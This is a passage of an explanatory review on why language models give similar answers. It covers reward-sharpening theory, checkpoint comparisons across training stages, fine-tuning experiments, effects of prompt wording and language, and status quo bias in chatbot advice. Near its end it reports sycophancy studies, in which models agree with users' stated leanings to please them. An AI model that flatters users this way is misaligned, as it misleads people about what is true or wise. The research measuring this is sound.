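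This is good evidence that a bias exists, but it barely constrains the value of γ. Correctness is only one part of quality. A well-organised reply may be both more helpful and more probable, and the estimate would count that as typicality bias. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, the whole-reply figure is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. γ would then be about 1.06 with β at 0.1, which is hardly any sharpening, and 6.7 with β at 0.001, which is extreme. Both values of β are plausible, so the measured bias is consistent with almost any amount of concentration.

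The formula also assumes that preference training starts from the base model, but it usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Any concentration caused by SFT is therefore present before preference training begins. In this case, the base probability enters the formula only through the raters' bias, and the trained probability is proportional to the SFT model's probability times p₀(y)^(α/β).

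### A single peak without biased raters

Preference training could concentrate answers even if raters had no typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach this conclusion from the same objective, a reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. For any two replies a and b, the optimum satisfies

log [ p*(a) / p*(b) ] = log [ p₀(a) / p₀(b) ] + [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β

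Developers often set β very low, so the last term magnifies small differences in reward. With β at 0.001, if one reply's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's grows by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

In the example of the four trees, suppose a reward model scores willow at 0.81 and the others at 0.80. No reward model is accurate to a hundredth of a point, so the difference is probably an error. With β at 0.001, this difference multiplies willow's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and willow's share rises from 10% to 99.96%. The training target itself puts nearly all the probability on one answer, so a better optimiser would only reach that result more reliably.

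If the rewards are exactly equal, the last term is zero and the trees keep their base shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity too, because a rare but equally good answer stays rare. But the good answers are no more concentrated than they were in the starting model.

In their experiment, training concentrated answers more than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary method, the trained model gave only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. At the true optimum, the two numbers would have kept their original ratio.

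Two later papers suggest why real training overshoots. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards fewer answers to maximising average reward itself, which the penalty only opposes. In the simplest form of such training, each step changes an answer's score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The score of an answer with a 40% share therefore rises four times as fast as that of an equally good answer with 10%, and the gap widens. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to limits on the distributions a network can represent. With right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal result is the starting distribution with the wrong answers removed. A network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and the nearly error-free distributions it can represent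 tend to give almost all the probability to a few safe answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried adjusting the rewards so that all sufficiently good replies should become equally likely. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often, so the model could vary its answers. On ordinary chat requests, however, there was less lost variety to restore, because the average number of distinct replies fell only from 4.01 to 3.96 or 3.88 with two standard methods, well within the margin of error.

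The single-peak argument is better at explaining why one model repeats itself than why different models agree. If small errors in a reward model determine which answer wins, companies with different reward models should end up with models that favor different trees. Agreement requires something the companies share, such as similar base models or raters with the same bias.

### Checkpoints from each stage

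Both arguments concern training on rewards, so if they were the main explanation, models should give varied answers until that stage. This can be tested because a few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each training stage. Parikh gave the census's 96 one-word prompts to checkpoints of OLMo and Tülu, two families of open models from the research institute Ai2. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 20 times. The table gives the share of each checkpoint's answers that matched the answer favoured by the 105 models in the main survey. Preference training here means direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model.

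| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three models, answers concentrate most during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT cut the entropy of the answers in a category from 3.19 bits to 1.35, and the two later stages together cut it by another 0.26 bits. Preference training made Tülu slightly less likely to give the favoured answers.

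Part of the jump at SFT is an artefact, because a base model may not answer the question at all, which lowers its share of favoured answers. Parikh therefore also compared, without sampling, the probabilities that models gave to the most common answers from all 105 models, about six per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68% of the categories, where chance would give 17%. In OLMo 3.1 32B this figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the probability on these answers rose from 44% to 58%.

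The answers kept their order while the first answer's lead grew, which is the effect of raising probabilities to a power above 1. But this change happened before the model had trained on any comparisons of replies, so raters' preferences cannot have caused it directly. They may have caused it indirectly, since many fine-tuning examples are replies written by other chatbots that had gone through preference training.

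Preference training can reduce diversity more when texts are longer. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the 70B version of Tülu 3, defining diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings. Diversity fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference training. SFT accounted for about 70% of the total loss, but preference training still cut the remaining diversity by about half.

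### How fine-tuning can narrow answers without teaching them

SFT datasets contain few requests to name a tree, so it is not obvious how SFT could affect the answer. Experiments with random numbers suggest a mechanism. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied 15 tasks that call for a random choice, such as rolling a die or picking a number from 0 to 100. They wrote 100 lead-ins, from a playful drum roll before a "lucky number" to a sober report of a calculation, and collected 2,000 answers after each.

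In the base models, the distribution depended heavily on the lead-in. For a random digit, one lead-in produced mostly 7s and another favoured 1. After SFT, all the lead-ins gave nearly the same distribution. It closely resembled a distribution that the base model had produced after one particular lead-in, and Samanta and colleagues call that earlier distribution the seed. Preference training and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the seed's main peaks. By the end of training, the total probability on those peaks was about 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and about 28% higher for Tülu 3.

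The match with the seed is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because Samanta and colleagues chose the closest of 100 candidates after seeing the SFT model's distribution. On more open tasks, such as naming a random colour or giving a one-word metaphor for time, their lead-ins did not recover a seed in the base model. Even so, the loss of sensitivity to the lead-in is clear for the random-choice tasks.

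This fits the idea that an answer distribution is an average over readings of the prompt. A base model's prompt could come from many kinds of document. The words "pick a number" could appear in a magic trick, a lottery advertisement or a programming exercise, and each makes different numbers likely. SFT teaches the model that it is almost always writing an assistant's reply to a user. Most of the probability then falls on one reading, and the answers that were already likely under that reading become likely overall, even if no fine-tuning example contains them.

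### Planting metaphors in the training data

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested directly whether fine-tuning examples can create a favoured answer. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary requests and replies from LIMA, a small public dataset with no metaphors, plus 30 requests for metaphors with replies in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of these 30 examples used the experiment's five topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images they expected models to favour for those topics.

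After this training, the model favoured one image for each of the five topics except hope, which had no clear favourite in its 100 samples. The examples taught a format, so the preferences must have come from elsewhere, presumably pre-training. With a different sentence pattern, "Like [image], [topic] is", the model gave similar images with somewhat less agreement.

Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per topic to the training data and asked for exactly the same thing at test time. In separate runs, they added the metaphor that had been most common for the topic, the second most common, the sixth most common, or an implausible one involving food.

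| Image in the added example | Frequency after training |
|---|---|
| Most common before | 48–92% |
| Sixth most common before | 1–12% |
| Food | None took hold |

Adding one example of an already common image to the fine-tuning data greatly strengthened the model's preference for that image. But when the data compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors. Examples comparing doubt to old sushi and nostalgia to a cupcake from a closed bakery also failed to make those images the most common. The model's most common image was a shadow for doubt and a photograph for nostalgia. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

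Their follow-up shows that this claim is too strong. When they repeated the implausible metaphor for time in the training data, the model learned it after five to seven copies. So fine-tuning can introduce a favoured answer, and the base model's preferences determine how many examples it takes. Five copies are about half a percent of a dataset this small, and they trained the model on the data 15 times, so the number doesn't transfer to commercial datasets with millions of examples. Fortier and colleagues also point out that they tested only five topics and fine-tuned only one base model.

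### Base models that answer like assistants

If the preferences come from pre-training, they should appear in a base model without any fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. When the text to be continued was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama's images were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. The answers converged when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, so that the text looked like the start of an assistant's reply.

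| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

Four words had much the same effect as a stage of training, at least for time. Three well-known metaphors placed before the request also made the answers converge. This supports the idea that SFT selects a way of answering that the base model already contains. (Whether it helps to think of the assistant as a character is a question for experiments on personas.)

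However, the results do not show that pre-training fixed the finished model's answer. The most common image differs between the three base models for time, nostalgia and, on a strict count, hope. Later training can also change which image is most common. Llama's most common image for language was a bridge after the assistant-like opening, but a map after Fortier and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the food metaphors. When they put nature-themed examples in the prompt, the base model's images shifted towards mist, fog and seeds. Several images therefore seem able to become a base model's most common answer, depending on the context or the training data.

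Recent pre-training data also contains a lot of text by chatbots. A base model given "Sure! Happy to help." may be imitating replies from earlier, fully trained assistants. Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other two, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its training data may have contained more such text. Convergence in a 2025 base model is therefore weaker evidence about human writing than the same result would be in a 2019 model.

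### Different training data, different stages

According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), earlier studies disagreed about which training stage makes answers less diverse. Some attributed the loss to SFT and others to preference training, usually based on different models and tasks. Karouzos et al. compared three lines of training that start from the same base model, OLMo 3 7B. The Think line produces a model that reasons before it answers, and its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models. The Instruct line's SFT data comes from more varied sources. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or preference training.

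Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions, and measured how much the replies to each prompt differed in meaning. The next table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each training stage, with the poems from Tülu for comparison.

| Training line | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
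|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |
| Tülu 3 70B, poems only (Zhang and colleagues) | 46% | 24% | – |

Think and Instruct end up with nearly the same answer diversity but lose it at different stages. In Think, nearly all the loss occurs during SFT, leaving little for preference training to remove. In Instruct, preference training removes 23 points. Preference training can therefore appear harmless or harmful depending on the training that came before it.

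The two SFT stages are hard to compare because the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the base model. At that point 38% of the diversity was left, and the Instruct line's SFT raised that to 62%, which shows that further fine-tuning on broader data can restore some variety. The lines also differ in their preference data, which may have contributed to the 23-point drop.

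RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This does not necessarily refute the single-peak argument, because the rewards came from particular domains, such as mathematics and code, and the average includes many tasks that those rewards barely affected. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, as expected if rewards narrow the answers they apply to.

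Some of the lost diversity had no value because it came from mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this by measuring diversity among correct replies only. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained among the correct programs, so most of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow precise instructions, 83% remained. Stories can't be marked correct or incorrect, but they show a similar trade-off between diversity and quality. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones and the finished models' to about 2.6, but an automated judge preferred the finished models' stories over 97% of the time. Better quality can't justify the lost diversity in answers to "Name a tree", because answers such as maple were already correct.

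Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, and the diversity of the final answers hardly changed. But Parikh found that models gave less conventional answers with reasoning switched off. The two results may be compatible, because Parikh used finished models that let users turn reasoning off, whereas the Think models always reason and Karouzos and colleagues had to force them to skip it. One-word answers are also a more sensitive measure of conventionality than the average similarity of longer texts.

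In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that fine-tuning data matters. They had models write stories that begin "Once upon a time" and recorded features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the pattern reversed in the developers' finished versions of the same models. Springer and colleagues suspected that large models learn the narrow range of subjects in the fine-tuning data more thoroughly. In their own SFT runs, the models that fitted the fine-tuning data best were the least varied, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

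Those results are correlations, but the researchers also ran an experiment. During pre-training, they placed short labels before each document describing its topic, domain and events. During SFT, they kept such labels in the examples but did not train the model to predict them. The model thus learned to write a good reply on a given subject, while its choice of subject still came from pre-training. Given a new request, it generated labels first and then a matching reply. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. A model can evidently follow instructions without narrowing its range of subjects so much.

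### Weighing the three accounts

Pre-training, fine-tuning examples and preference training mostly explain different things, though they are often presented as rival explanations. Pre-training is the best candidate for explaining why models favour "oak" over "willow". Base models already rank the eventual favourite first in most categories, far more often than chance, and a single added example can promote a likely image much more easily than an unlikely one. But in roughly a third or more of the categories, the base model ranks another answer first, so something later must change the order. Neither Parikh nor Fortier and colleagues could predict the favourites from word frequency, so it remains unclear what in the training text produces them.

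Most of the concentration most likely appears during fine-tuning, at least in open models. Fine-tuning probably works in two ways. It commits the model to an assistant's way of answering, which is enough to bring out a favourite that was already there, and it passes on the limited range of subjects in its examples. Experiments by Fortier and colleagues are evidence for the first, and experiments by Springer and colleagues are evidence for the second. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse fine-tuning data would help much, but the partial recovery in the Instruct line is a reason to think it could.

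Preference training has the most developed theory of any stage, but its measured effects are the least consistent. They ranged from roughly nothing for one-word answers to a halving of the remaining diversity for poems. These measurements may understate its effect, because the fine-tuning data for the Instruct line came from GPT models that had undergone preference training themselves. If those models had a narrow range of answers, the Instruct models would learn it during SFT, and a comparison of checkpoints would wrongly attribute the lost diversity to SFT instead of preference training.

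All of this evidence on training stages comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish intermediate checkpoints, and their later training stages may be longer and use different rewards. Parikh describes extending the findings to those chatbots as an analogy.

"Serendipity", the most common answer to "Pick a word", fits none of the accounts well. Parikh gave this prompt to each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B about 200 times. The base model never produced the word in 199 answers. After SFT it was the top answer, with 27 of 198 (14%). Its share fell to 7% after preference training and to 2% after reinforcement learning.

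Raising probabilities to a power cannot do this, because it never makes a rare answer more likely than a common one. Preference training did not favour "serendipity" in this model either, since the word's share halved at that stage. Pre-training could still explain the result. A word with a probability of 1.5% would be missing from 199 samples about one time in twenty, and "serendipity" may be much more likely in a reply that sounds like an assistant's. Nobody has reported testing this by putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the prompt.

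The fine-tuning data offers a more direct explanation. The word "serendipity" occurs in 395 of OLMo's 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these show a model using software tools, including one that returns a random word, most often "serendipity" (21 times). Since a few copies were enough to teach a small model an implausible metaphor, a few hundred examples might be enough here. But the evidence is only a correlation, and two smaller models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, never gave the word in 50 attempts at any stage. The examples also don't explain why the word makes up 46% of answers across the 105 models in the survey but only 2% in the finished OLMo. Parikh proposes fine-tuning the same base model twice, with and without the examples that contain the word, which would at least show whether they cause the answer in OLMo.

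## Changing the wording, frame or language without naming an answer

Two prompts that mean almost the same thing can produce very different distributions of answers. Rewording a question without naming an answer shows how much a model's default answer depends on the exact prompt, with no risk that the model is just repeating a suggestion.

### Synonyms and adjectives

The prompt "Name a gemstone" produced one of the most even splits in the census, with diamond at 30% of the answers, sapphire at 27%, ruby at 21% and emerald at 14%. When Parikh asked for "a precious stone" instead, to match the wording of the student norms, diamond's share rose to 88%. Jewellers traditionally call exactly these four stones precious, so the new wording shifted answers toward diamond without excluding the other three.

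The 88% comes from 44 models and the 30% from all 105, but the smaller panel cannot explain the jump. Those 44 models supplied about 42% of the gemstone answers. If 88% of theirs had been "diamond", the overall share would have been at least 37%. Perhaps the training text associates "precious" with price, and so with diamond, the best-known expensive stone, while "gemstone" appears more often in text about colours and birthstones. Parikh did not test this guess.

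An adjective can also change which answers are correct. "Name an unusual fruit" rules out the apple, which dominated the answers to the plain prompt. The same 44 models named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain prompt. Even so, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan", while the nine least common fruits together made up 16%.

The adjective therefore replaced one very strong favourite with two weaker ones. Durian is the models' most common answer to this prompt, though ordinary markets across South-East Asia sell it. "Orange" would probably have been a more surprising answer, since it appeared in only 3 of 828 answers to the plain prompt. The models seem to treat "unusual fruit" as a category with well-known examples, rather than as a request for something that few others would say. Someone who adds the adjective will avoid the answer that most users get, but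 will often get the same answer as other people who add it.

### Requests for originality

Longer instructions might increase variety more than one adjective does. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method designed to make replies more varied, found that they stayed similar, and concluded that developers would have to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that this ignored an easier remedy, changing the prompt.

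One study tested five variants of the request "Write a metaphor about [topic]", all of which were written before any data were collected. The first asked for a creative metaphor, the second for an original and memorable one without clichés, and the third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then deliberately do something else. Fifteen models answered each variant 50 times on each of 12 topics, and the resulting 45,000 replies were compared with 9,000 replies to the plain request.

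The replies became clearly more varied, as measured by embeddings. One measure, effective rank, estimates the number of independent directions in which the replies vary. With the poet prompt, it rose from 17 to 29 on average within a single model, and from 44 to 120 for all the models' replies pooled. Each of the five variants produced more varied replies than the plain request in about 80 to 92% of 108 comparisons across topics and measures. Longer replies do not explain the increase, because the variant with the largest gain produced the shortest replies. However, the average positions of different models' replies moved apart much less, and on one of the three measures not at all.

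Embeddings also change with vocabulary and sentence structure, so a more colourful description of the same river would count as variety. To check for this, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the main idea of each reply.

| | Plain request | Strongest variants |
|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, as a share of replies with a label | 48% | 34–35% |
| Most common idea, as a share of all replies | 39% | 18–20% |
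| Replies that the labelling model could not classify | 20% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The most common idea's share fell considerably. The effective number of ideas rose only slightly, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The unclassified replies make both results hard to interpret. Their share rose by about as much as the most common idea's share of all replies fell. The additional unclassified replies may all have expressed that idea in obscure language, in which case it stayed about as common as before. Or they may have contained new ideas too strange for the labelling model to name, in which case the count of ideas is too low. The second explanation seems likelier for prompts that demand startling images, but the labels can't confirm it. Schaeffer and colleagues also leave open whether the reworded prompts produced better metaphors or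 only odder ones.

In the fifth variant, which told models to differ from one another, models that all correctly predict the others will write about a river, and so avoid it, may still arrive at the same second choice. The census found this kind of agreement among models that did not give the most common answer. It may partly explain why the effective number of ideas stayed near 4 despite the instruction.

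### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of convergence, also designed a prompting method to counteract it, called Verbalized Sampling. In their example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of writing "Tell me a joke about coffee". Five separate requests for one joke all produced the same pun about a coffee that got mugged, while a single request for five produced five different jokes, with stated probabilities from 0.07 to 0.18.

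A model that always gives its most probable reply can still produce variety if that reply contains several different answers. The most probable reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most probable reply to a request for five is a list of different jokes. When the request also mentions probabilities, Zhang and colleagues argue, the most probable reply approximates the distribution that the model learned in pre-training.

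They tested this last step by asking for US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pre-training text (the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.12). When asked directly for one state, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. So the stated probabilities poorly predict the model's answers to the direct question, and look more like an estimate of how often people write about each state.

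The method combines a list with probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues also tested a list without the probabilities. In the table, diversity is the same embedding-based measure used for the Tülu poems. Coverage is the share of known correct answers that appeared among 100 answers to each of 40 questions, such as "Name a US state". The figures are averages over the models tested.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
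|---|---|---|---|
| Poems (diversity) | 11% | 18% | 22% |
| Stories (diversity) | 22% | 30% | 35% |
| Jokes (diversity) | 30% | 59% | 63% |
| Short answers (coverage) | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Verbalized Sampling raised diversity in the three writing tasks by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On these measures, the plain list accounts for most of that gain, from about 60% for stories to nearly 90% for jokes, and for about 95% of the gain in coverage. Coverage rises partly because of the list format. The 100 answers came in five lists of 20, and a list of states seldom names the same state twice, so one list alone can cover 40% of the states.

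Human ratings showed a greater benefit from mentioning probabilities. Thirty people per task rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes averaged 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities, which agrees with the embeddings. For stories, the plain list barely changed the rating (from 2.74 to 2.76), but probabilities raised it to 3.06. Poems showed a similar pattern, with ratings of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. A plain list is probably enough for short answers, while mentioning probabilities seems to help with longer texts.

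After preference training, the poems that Tülu 3 70B wrote on direct request had about a quarter of the base model's diversity. With Verbalized Sampling, poems from the same checkpoint had about two thirds. Much of the variety that seemed lost in training was therefore still in the model, but direct requests did not bring it out.

Both kinds of list lowered the quality of the writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less in larger models. Versions that had the model reason first, or that spread the requests over several turns, avoided this loss and raised quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Asking for too many candidates in a single request lowered quality, and on the short questions the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 96%.

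A user who needs one answer still has to choose from the list, and always taking the most probable item may produce the model's usual answer. A program can pick an item at random, or the user can ask only for answers with a probability below, say, 1%, which increased diversity further in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The diversity scores compare replies from the same model, so they don't show whether models from two companies would give the same five jokes, though the durian example is a reason to suspect some overlap.

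### Existing policies and new ones

When a question calls for a contested judgement, changing its frame can reverse a model's advice. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports an experiment from *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place.

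In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would sacrifice 1% of the emissions they save. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps and presented every case both as a new plan and as an existing one. Six chatbots each answered all 4,800 prompts. Another model sorted the 28,800 replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

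The chatbots supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Apart from any unclear replies, a clear majority therefore favoured going ahead under the first frame and not going ahead under the second. A researcher who used only one frame would have found a fairly stable answer and could have mistaken it for a view about birds and turbines.

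ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of support were on average 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The odds are the probability of support divided by the probability of anything else, so readers who take them as probabilities will overestimate the difference. The percentages above, 70% and 34%, give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios.

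Some preference for existing policies is reasonable. A policy in force has usually survived some scrutiny, and repealing it has drawbacks, so the word "existing" adds information as well as changing the frame. But the preference here is large. Suppose, for simplicity, that a chatbot supports any plan whose cost is below some limit. Since the costs ran evenly from 1% to 100%, support of 34% for new plans and 70% for existing ones would correspond to limits of 34% and 70%. Real replies didn't always follow such a limit, since the chatbot in the turbine example rejected a new plan that cost only 1%.

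Earlier work suggests another possible cause. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might help more people. They were also biased towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their recommendation. Wording had some influence on people too, but they did not show this pattern.

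A bias towards "no" can look like a bias towards the status quo. In the turbine example, answering "no" to introducing the pause and "no" to repealing it both leave current policy unchanged. But the University of Waterloo describes the 70% as "yes" answers to whether to proceed with a plan already in place. A bias towards "no" would reduce support for existing plans when questions are worded that way, so it could not explain the result. To separate the two biases, an experiment would need to ask about both keeping and repealing the same existing policy.

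The effect was also weaker outside policy questions. ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative. The old car is evidence of the user's preferences and whether they can charge at home, so recommending a similar one may be good advice.

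### The language of the prompt

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports models' answers to the census's "Pick a word" prompt in 44 languages. In English, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries, and that word made up 41% of answers. It was not the most common answer in any other language.

| Most common word | Languages |
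|---|---|
| Serendipity | English |
| Sky | Persian, Malay and seven Indic languages |
| Sun | Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian |
| Peace | Amharic, Arabic and Hebrew |
| Cat | Japanese and Polish |

Changing the language of a prompt changes which idea models choose most often, as other changes to the prompt did with "precious stone" and "unusual fruit". If models chose an idea first and then put it into the user's language, the same idea should be the most common answer in every language that has a word for it. English has words for the sky and the sun, but neither was among the five most common English answers in the larger census, which were "serendipity", "apple", "ephemeral", "hello" and "lantern".

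It is harder to say why a particular word is the most common answer in a particular language. The word for peace in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic is also used in greetings, so some of those answers may be closer to the English "hello" than to a statement about peace. Culture does not obviously explain why Japanese and Polish have the same most common answer, or why Spanish and Russian do. "Sky", "sun" and "cat" are words that beginners learn first, while "serendipity" and "ephemeral" are words that English speakers like to collect. Models may have learned from English text that a request to pick a word calls for an interesting one, but this is speculation and would need to be tested on the training data.

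The language of a question may also affect the answer by suggesting where the user lives. In the Waterloo study, chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were from Norway, where such cars dominate new sales, than to users from Canada. For both countries, they recommended electric cars less often than people there buy them. A question in Norwegian could have a similar effect without mentioning Norway. An experiment could separate the effect of language from that of location by asking in Norwegian on behalf of someone who lives in Canada, and in English on behalf of someone who lives in Norway.

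"Pick a word" is an extreme case because the possible answers are all the words in a language, so translating the prompt replaces the whole set. Trees and tools are much the same in every language, so models might keep choosing the equivalents of "oak" and "hammer" after translation more often than they did for "serendipity". Parikh proposes translating all the prompts and having native speakers check them, to find out whether such favourites come from English text or from the models themselves.

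## Naming a position in the prompt

People often have an answer in mind when they consult a chatbot. Someone who asks whether governments should cancel student debt may tell the model that they favour cancelling it. If the model then recommends cancelling it, the reply is harder to interpret than the answer "diamond" was after "precious stone", because the prompt already contained the answer.

A prompt can name a position in three main ways. It can mention the position ("Some economists would cancel the debt"), give the user's own leaning ("I'm leaning towards cancelling it"), or tell the model to argue for it ("Make the best case for cancelling it"). An instruction to argue changes the task, so a one-sided reply is what the user asked for and isn't evidence of which side the model would have chosen.

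When a model agrees with a user's leaning, researchers often suspect sycophancy, which is agreement meant to please the user. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) found that five chatbots of the time agreed with users' opinions about three times as often as they disagreed. Talking a model out of a correct answer is a separate problem, which researchers can measure by the model's error rate. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) put a false argument before questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost never missed, and its error rate rose from 1% to 67%. On an open question neither answer is an error, so researchers need another way to tell whether a model agrees too much.

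### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat and whether to rent or buy a home. Each decision had two defensible options. The prompt either asked neutrally about one option ("Is Luna the better choice?") or stated that it was better and added a tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?" or "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). The models had to answer yes or no.

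Parikh asked about both options of every decision and averaged the results, which cancels out the models' own preferences. A model that prefers Luna to Willow should say yes to Luna and no to Willow, for an average of 50% yes, and a model with the opposite preference should have the same average. Parikh also checked the results with two other wordings of the neutral question.

| Neutral question | Agreement when neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
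|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

With the simplest wording, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average, but the effect ranged from +32 points for MythoMax, a small open model, to −42 for Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier round with 45 models, the range was +32 to −32. In most model families, the effect became negative in newer releases. It went from +4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It never became negative for DeepSeek's models.

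Some of the older models' agreement was just a habit of saying "yes". When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the effect on MythoMax shrank from +32 to +4. Newer models' resistance held up better. Of the 49 models that had clearly resisted "right?", 48 still did so with letters. This resistance isn't always disagreement, since a human reader judged about half of the longer replies that began with "no" to be refusals or versions of "it depends".

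Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with a claim ending in "maybe?" than with one ending in "right?". Parikh reported that in the earlier round, "maybe?" also raised agreement above the neutral question in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. Because "maybe?" also weakens the claim, the higher agreement may not reflect indulgence towards hesitant users. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean only that Luna might be better, and a model can agree with that and also agree that Willow might be. The 68% agreement in the table suggests that this often happened, because a model that consistently picked one of the two names would average 50%.

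"Should I go with Luna?" partly tests this explanation. It asks only whether Luna is good enough, so adding "maybe?" weakens the claim less. "Maybe?" raised agreement by only about 4 points over the neutral question, although agreement with the neutral question was already 71%, which left less room for an increase. Agreement was still 21 points higher with "maybe?" than with "right?". Tone therefore seems to have an effect of its own, but most of the 21-point difference came from models agreeing less with "right?".

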